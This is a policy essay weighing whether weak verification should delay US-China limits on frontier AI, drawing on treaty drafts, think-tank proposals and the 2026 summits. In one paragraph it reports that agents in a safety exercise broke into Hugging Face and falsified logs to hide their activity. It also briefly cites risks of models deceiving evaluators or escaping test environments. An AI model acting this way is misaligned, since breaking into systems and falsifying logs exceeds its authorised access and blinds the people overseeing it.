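| H100-equivalents at a site | MIRI's target for registering it | Time the site needs for 10^24 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
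| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years |

At the three larger sizes in the table, governments would register a site shortly before it could finish a banned run that began on the first day. At the smallest size, registration would come at about the same time as the end of the run. Some sites between the listed sizes could finish well before registration. A site of 900 chips, for example, could escape registration until day 100 but would need only 13 days for the run. MIRI believes that models trained at this scale with 2025 algorithms are not dangerous, so an early violation would do little harm by itself.

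One clause directly answers the argument for waiting by requiring operators to switch off any group of chips whose activity the agreement's technical body cannot establish. Inspectors must then check that the chips stay off, which they can do with a power meter. Poor tools would therefore raise the expense of complying without making the limit easy to evade. As the tools improved, operators could switch more machines back on. But companies would lose income from every idle chip, so they would press the technical body to accept weaker checks. The clause also covers only declared chips.

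If delay were dangerous, the head of the agreement's technical body could change a threshold at once. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the agreement's council approved it. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, each with a veto, so either could prevent a tighter limit from lasting.

The veto weakens enforcement more. Inspectors could enter a suspect site within 24 hours, up to twenty times a year in each country, but only if the council agreed by consensus. China and the United States could therefore each block inspections in their own territory. A finding that either had broken the agreement would presumably need consensus too.

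The remaining tools are national intelligence and force. Each country would run its own verification effort, and an article on "protective actions" would let a member sabotage a forbidden project or, as a last resort, destroy its hardware by military means. This makes the violator's loss in the deterrence condition very large. It also makes a mistaken accusation much more dangerous than it would be in an agreement whose members could only protest or leave.

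MIRI also proposes banning research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. It cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability has fallen threefold a year, the slower of the two rates assumed earlier. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone provided about two years of such progress. Both governments would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. This might reveal the departures that whole-lab inspectors could not explain. MIRI estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. It concedes that a few researchers with ordinary computers could probably work on a different approach to AI unnoticed.

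The draft has no end date. A country could leave with twelve months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large groups of chips. That condition is stricter than those MIRI found in earlier treaties. A government that doubted the agreement would last might refuse to join on those terms.

MIRI acknowledges that governments do not yet want such an agreement, and sketches a gradual route that it calls hypothetical. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration. Later, they would exchange confidential yearly reports on their most powerful systems and warn each other of large training runs. They would then test ways of checking how chips are used, and negotiate limits. The ban would start only after that, so verification would come first, as advocates of waiting want. MIRI adds a specific limit for these steps to work toward.

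MIRI argues for hurrying because verification may get harder. At present inspectors would mainly have to establish that nobody was training a new model. Once companies have a model that can do AI research by itself, inspectors would also have to find out what its many copies were working on. The 2026 tests of power monitoring are consistent with this argument. They showed that monitoring could distinguish training from everyday use of a model, but did not examine whether it could distinguish harmless use from dangerous use. MIRI also claims that chips will spread to more places while governments wait, which is consistent with the growth in untracked chips.

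*AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (80000_Hours, 2026) describes a longer scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo's team. In it, the United States and China make a verified deal to ban runaway self-improvement, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040, after a cautious decade of safety work. Like MIRI's gradual route, the scenario describes how events could go but gives no evidence that they will.

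### Preparing without a limit

IFP proposes that the American government prepare for a limit without adopting one. It defines pacing as a conditional rule. Officials would first determine which kinds of automated AI research are dangerous, and at what point. If companies passed that point, the government would give them incentives to move staff and chips to other work, such as safety research or wider use of existing AI. AI could still improve much faster under this rule than it does today.

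The preparation would include at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government office that tests AI models. It would lead a consortium with industry to build test hardware and one fully verifiable data centre. Intelligence agencies would develop ways to monitor foreign computing without the other side's consent. The United States would also tighten export controls to extend its lead and gain more time.

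IFP chose measures that would be worth having even if AI research proves hard to automate, and its evidence on how hard that will be is mixed. It cites a simple forecast by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, that AI will do more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. It also reports that Epoch AI's benchmarks showed no recent acceleration in AI capabilities as of August 2026. A government can build a verifiable data centre before deciding which is the better guide, but it cannot postpone that decision indefinitely. Because IFP rejects limits that only one side obeys, its conditional rule could not take effect without some way to check China's compliance.

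Other proposals put diplomacy first. In Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a progressive American think tank listed five results it wanted from the two governments' September dialogue on AI:

1. An emergency channel for urgent safety problems.
2. A shared definition of a "genuine security threat" from AI.
3. A working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting.
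4. A promise to publish research on keeping AI under control.
5. A joint statement by the two presidents.

None of these needs inspectors, mostly because a broken promise would do the other side little harm. The think tank suggests that the United States might publish some safety research even if China did not, since safer Chinese models would also benefit Americans.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whom the White House had chosen to lead the American delegation, said on 8 September that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause". The Center for American Progress replies that Beijing has selfish reasons to cooperate. It thinks the Communist Party fears chaos from an uncontrollable AI model, and expects the most likely cause to be an American company releasing one too early. Its evidence is a speech in which Xi Jinping said AI must always stay under human control,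 but many governments say the same while building AI as fast as they can.

Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, expects even less from negotiation. He thinks enforceable binding agreements are probably impossible for now, and that any that came would be "a bonus". Under his plan for "AI safety in parallel", each country would reduce the risks from its own AI because its own security requires it, whatever the other did. Officials and scientists would meet to compare tests for dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens or evading human control. Sheehan would share a technique even with an adversary if it made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable.

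These meetings would not verify anything, but Sheehan argues that American officials can tell from a serious technical conversation whether their Chinese counterparts have thought hard about a risk, which helps predict what they will do. He opposes loosening chip controls in exchange for Chinese safety measures, because he thinks a government that adopted such measures only as a concession would implement them badly. He admits that the approach "might well prove insufficient". It is weakest where competition pushes a government to take risks it would otherwise avoid, because then each side's caution depends on what it believes about the other.

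### Whether the secrets have already leaked

Critics of whole-lab inspection worry that Chinese inspectors would bring home everything American companies know. A commentary in AI Frontiers argues that most of this knowledge already leaks. Staff move between companies, publish research and describe breakthroughs in internal chat, foreign governments can bribe or threaten them, and hackers can get in through the networks and hardware. This is plausible, but the commentary gives no figures and no case in which a rival acquired a laboratory's main secrets.

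The reply is probably too strong. If secrets escaped so easily, Chinese companies would be nearly level with American ones, but MIRI estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company was about six months behind. American chip controls explain part of that gap, so it doesn't measure how much secrecy protects. Still, the American government acts as though there are still secrets to protect. It accuses Chinese companies of distillation, training a model on a better model's answers, and IFP wants it to do more to stop them.

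If spies could already see inside every laboratory, both governments would learn of forbidden training runs without inspectors. AI Frontiers calls for inspectors because they would see more than spies do, but that also means companies would lose more secrets to them. Almost all of its examples of leaks are American, so they do not show that Washington knows enough about Chinese laboratories to do without inspections there.

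Rules on inspectors' access could reduce the loss of secrets. The MIRI draft would let inspectors read training code and data under supervision, with a record of what they opened, and would bar them from removing data or storage devices. This protects large files such as a finished model, but does little to protect a new training method that an inspector could remember and write down on one page. An effective limit would also make stolen methods less useful, because the thief could not apply them in a very large training run. That benefit would end with the limit, but inspectors would still remember what they had learned.

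### False assurance

Some critics think a weakly checked agreement is worse than none because it makes governments complacent. Their best evidence is Iraq, which worked on a nuclear bomb near buildings that inspectors visited.

MIRI's plan would keep American and Chinese intelligence services working alongside the joint body and would switch off any chips that nobody could check. Advocates of the interim deal would rely mainly on intelligence services anyway. Sheehan argues that governments with no information assume the worst about each other, so even a poor channel for information may calm a race.

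History partly supports the design. After signing SALT I in 1972, the United States kept photographing Soviet missile bases and raised its suspicions in private. The nuclear inspectorate, by contrast, failed because governments left it to others to find undeclared sites. Governments could repeat that mistake under any of the AI plans, and whole-lab inspection carries the greatest risk. A government that could read every message in the known Chinese companies might feel so well informed that it stopped looking for unknown ones.

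### What the leader gives up

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party, which could use powerful AI for repression and to change the balance of power. Officials who agree think an early limit would benefit the country that is behind.

MIRI lists the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of its draft agreement. It accepts that loss because it considers racing more dangerous, arguing that even a 10% chance of human extinction would be unacceptable. It supports that figure with surveys and statements by experts, who disagree widely. MIRI's argument fails for a reader who puts the danger near zero, no matter how well inspectors could check the agreement.

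Advocates of the interim deal say instead that the United States could pause briefly and still be ahead. They guess that China would need 10 to 14 months to catch up to where American companies had stopped, partly because it could no longer copy newer American models. A three-month pause that China did not match would then leave a lead of 7 to 11 months. MIRI estimates the lead at six months, based on published comparisons of models, so the same pause would leave only three. Six such pauses in a row, long enough to finish Lucid's first test, would use up the whole lead on either estimate.

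The American lead would shrink even if nobody cheated, because under a common threshold the United States would stop at the limit while China roughly caught up. Better verification cannot prevent this. The prospect of losing the lead is the main reason an American government might refuse a limit it could check perfectly. IFP proposes lengthening the lead first through tighter export controls, which would make a limit safer for Washington. But Beijing already objects to those controls as an attempt to hold China back, so tightening them could make China less willing to accept a limit.

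### Limits that outlast their purpose

The 1972 freeze on launchers did not cover multiple warheads, and a first limit on AI could miss something just as important. MIRI tries to avoid this by letting the technical body revise thresholds, definitions and the list of approved methods. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Outer Space Treaty, which MIRI cites as precedents, have never been formally amended, and governments have adapted them by other means. Under the draft, either government could also veto a lasting change, and might do so if it benefited from an outdated threshold.

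Whole-lab inspection is less vulnerable, because inspectors would judge researchers' work and not just count operations. But both governments would still have to agree to each new rule, and they might disagree about whether a given experiment was safety work. IFP avoids this problem only by leaving its thresholds unset, and someone would have to set them during a period of rapid change.

Critics of the interim deal also worry that governments with a temporary limit might feel less need to negotiate a good one. The advocates expect the opposite, because they think a frightened government would spend heavily on verification during the delay. They point to the $4.6 trillion that Washington provided in Covid relief. That figure shows how much a government can spend in an emergency, but it is little evidence of what officials would spend once a deal had made the emergency seem less urgent.

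The historical record is mixed on whether limited first agreements lead to stronger ones. SALT I's five-year Interim Agreement outlasted its term, and the Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors after half a century. The INF Treaty's inspections, however, prepared the way for the larger ones in START I. Because those inspections were already working, the treaty is a better precedent for expanding an existing system than for creating one after a limit is in force.

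Shortening the deal would not solve the problem. A fixed end date puts pressure on the negotiators, but it also lets companies time their next large run for that date. MIRI's rule about switching off chips is more promising, because companies would lose money while the verification tools were poor and would have a reason to pay for better ones. No arms control agreement has tested that incentive on private firms of this size, and they might find it cheaper to lobby their governments to repeal the rule.

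## What the United States and China agreed in 2026

An early limit on frontier AI will mean little unless the United States and China accept it. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in May, September and November 2026 and dealt with AI each time. They made several promises that neither side has a published way of checking, and they accepted no limit on building frontier models. If weak verification keeps states from signing limits, some evidence of that should appear in what the two governments accepted, what they rejected and the reasons they gave.

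### The September summit

American and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year Xi and President Biden agreed in Lima that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva dialogue ended after the change of government in Washington, mainly because of how it was staffed, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers then went more than two years without official talks. In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to resume them.

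To prepare the next step, Bessent, the treasury secretary, met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York for roughly eight hours. The American side proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. During Xi's state visit to Washington on 23–25 September, the presidents agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for incidents.

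The two governments published separate accounts, which agree on the substance of the dialogue and the channel. Neither contains a limit on frontier AI. The White House's fact sheet, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), says the leaders agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' list, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), calls it AI throughout and adds that the two armed forces will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

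They also do not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what notice each side would owe the other. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) compares the channel unfavourably with the 1963 hotline, which worked because Washington and Moscow both knew what a nuclear incident looked like.

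Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system that requires its large AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and probably assign technical staff to the work. He thinks a likely trigger for a notification is an AI agent that breaks into websites in either country. Agents have already broken into a third party's systems. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models got into the AI platform Hugging Face and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. If agents hide what they do, a government might fail to report an incident because the company had not noticed it.

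The channel therefore gives each side only what the other knows and chooses to share. Governments can accept this because they lose little if the other side withholds information. If Beijing did not report an incident, Washington would be in roughly the same position as without the channel, provided it had kept up its own monitoring.

### What the leaders said in Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent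 says*).

The Chinese account is vaguer. Xi said that the two countries should work together against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, notes that the Chinese foreign ministry named no restrictions on military systems. The claim that the understanding covers military systems therefore rests on statements by American officials. Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought at least minimal safeguards would be good, but when asked what those would be, he said they had not gone into definitions (*Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*).

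Without definitions, nobody can say what would break the promise. It might allow a commander to approve a whole operation and leave each strike to software, or it might require a commander to confirm every strike. As of late November, neither government had explained how the arrangement would work or be monitored, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Monitoring would be very hard because a satellite can photograph a missile launch but can't show whether a person or a program ordered it. The proof would be in command records, which no army shows to a rival.

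Both governments could accept this because neither obviously wants to let a machine start a war. The promise would become harder to keep if armies came to believe that only software could respond quickly enough to stop an attack. A state might then have a reason to cheat, and its rival would have no way to notice.

Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, but the steps reported at the start of that month were domestic. American AI companies met the administration's new Super Intelligence Force to discuss the voluntary safety accord they had signed with Trump in September. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), the companies promised to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and they want an independent committee to meet by 31 January 2027 to assess compliance. Such auditors could supply the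 company reports that Triolo thinks an incident channel needs, but they would not give Beijing any information directly.

### Why each government refused more

Just before his September talks with Xi, Trump wrote that they would discuss AI at length but that he preferred to "leave it exactly where it is", which he said was also China's position (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)). He said he wanted to avoid new guardrails to preserve American leadership. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that he was still rejecting global regulation on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent defended the American lead on security grounds, arguing that strong American laboratories are the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use in cyberattacks.

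Beijing has been less explicit. On 14 September Reuters asked the Chinese foreign ministry about the calls to slow frontier development and about Dario Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would threaten American security. The spokesman answered that threat narratives, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology interviewed by The Indian Express, reads this as a response to the framing, not a position on any particular way of slowing down. He points out that Amodei's essay proposes both slowing development and blocking chip sales to China, so Beijing is likely to weigh the proposal's effect on its competitive position as well as on safety.

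Washington objects to a common threshold that could let China catch up, while Beijing objects to a slowdown that leaves American chip controls in place. Better monitoring would not weaken either objection.

China acknowledges the danger. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published by a Chinese standards committee, lists as risks models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments. But the framework is guidance, and it gives outside evaluators no legal right to follow a model's training.

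### The chip rules of November

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the new rule requires licences for shipping such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and exempts companies headquartered in the United States. The rule took effect the day Trump met Xi. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

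The rule is good evidence that Washington treats computing power as a competitive advantage. Trump also suggested that Nvidia might sell its Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced, which fits this view.

American officials would learn more from the rule's licence applications about who is buying chips in places where a Chinese developer could rent them, which would help with compute accounting. But Bessent also said that China was ordering few of the H200 chips it may still buy, because it is trying to build its own supply. Chips made in China are the hardest for outsiders to count. Bessent thinks Chinese manufacturers are "probably many years behind", so this gap in the records is smaller now than it may become.

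### The call by 22 leaders

Shortly before the Washington summit, 22 political leaders from 20 other countries and the European Union asked for more in "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", issued alongside the UN General Assembly. The signatories' countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. According to the Tribune, they proposed that companies publish safety protocols, with mandatory testing and outside review, and that governments build common standards and report serious incidents to one another. They also proposed that the UN consider creating a body, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds.

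These leaders proposed common standards together with a body to check them, and did not ask for verification to mature first. The INF Treaty likewise introduced limits and inspectors together. However, the United States and China, where most frontier AI companies are based, did not sign, and neither did Britain, Japan, South Korea or India. The signatories were therefore largely asking for checks on other countries' laboratories. Their call is good evidence that countries without leading AI companies want verification, but little evidence of what a state will accept when it has to give up its own lead.

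Some signatories have something to contribute. An international inspectorate would need access to data centres in places where Chinese companies can rent computing power abroad, such as Singapore, which is one of the five countries in the American chip rule for that reason.

### Confidence-building and arms control

A commentary in War on the Rocks (2026) classes the September measures as confidence-building rather than arms control. It argues that they would not restrain either country's AI development or change the balance between them, and that they include no means of verification or enforcement. Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps that reduce the risk of accidental war by making rivals more transparent to each other. The commentary's example of this risk is a false AI-generated intelligence report that nearly "started a war" between the two countries during the American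 operation against Iran in spring 2026.

There is good precedent for such measures. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and American officials used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1987 the two countries added centres for reducing nuclear risk, and in 2013 they extended their work to cyber crises. Barack Obama used the hotline in October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election.

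They are also easy to abandon. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement. According to the commentary, negotiating such measures can also become an end in itself.

This reading fits the published texts. The September commitments are a weak precedent for binding limits, because a promise to talk and to report accidents does not limit anything. Those who want to start now might still cite them as proof that the two powers will accept commitments they cannot check. The Shenzhen understanding is a closer precedent because it forbids something, but it does not cover the building of frontier models.

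Confidence-building does not rule out arms control either. The hotline dates from the same year as the Limited Test Ban Treaty, and the 1972 agreement on preventing incidents at sea, another of the commentary's examples, dates from the same year as SALT I. These two coincidences don't show whether talking made the limits easier to agree on. The AI channel would also need a wider remit before officials could use it to raise suspected violations, as they did in SALT I's Standing Consultative Commission.

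### Whether verification was the obstacle

Verification seems to have mattered less than advocates of waiting for it assume. Both governments accepted promises that required little of them, even though there was no published way to check those promises. When they rejected more demanding ones, they talked about leadership and confrontation.

Officials who want to refuse a limit can cite verification as a respectable excuse, as American officials did, for example, against the protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001. Trump did not use this excuse in 2026, which is mildly telling. Bessent came closest when he said in September that the Chinese would not pause. That is a claim about what Beijing wants, but an official who doubted that he could catch a Chinese violation might say the same thing.

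Under the bargaining condition for signing, two states can give the same reason for refusing even if better verification would persuade only one of them. Suppose a state thinks its rival has an even chance of cheating, and would lose five times as much from undetected cheating as it would gain from a limit that both sides keep. It will refuse if its chance of catching a violation is 46% and sign if that chance is above 80%, so verification is the obstacle. A state that would be worse off even if both sides kept the limit, because it would lose its lead, will refuse even if it is certain to catch every violation. Today both states would refuse, and both could truthfully say that they must not fall behind.

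In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), Edelman said that the two governments do not trust each other on these issues and that the unofficial talks between Brookings and Tsinghua University rest on mutual interest. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, put more weight on the AI race. He told a panel that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and that the modest results of September may be close to the most the relationship allows.

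At the September summit Trump also advocated nuclear arms control talks among the United States, Russia and China, so his administration does not object to limits as such. He may want limits only where the means of checking them are mature. But China has far fewer warheads than the United States and leads in neither nuclear weapons nor AI, so he may simply favour limits that would hold back a rival who is catching up. The talks appear in the American fact sheet but not in the Chinese list of outcomes, which suggests that Beijing was not eager, even though half a century of experience with nuclear verification was available.

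Public statements are poor evidence of motive. In September Trump wanted to leave AI exactly where it was, and in November he favoured minimal safeguards but rejected global regulation. He was also speaking to voters, companies and Xi at the same time. Neither government had publicly proposed a specific limit, so neither had to explain in detail why it would not sign one.

An offer that both sides could already check would reveal more about a government's motives than further speeches. Washington could propose that each government give notice of training runs in its few largest data centres, which satellites can watch, or that engineers from both countries test monitoring devices together. The signers of "Pacing the Frontier" asked the American government to support such devices, and the Institute for Progress wants officials to use the dialogue to prepare them. A government held back mainly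 by weak verification would have reason to accept either offer. One that wanted to protect its lead would probably refuse to give notice of its training runs, since that would show its rival how far ahead it was.
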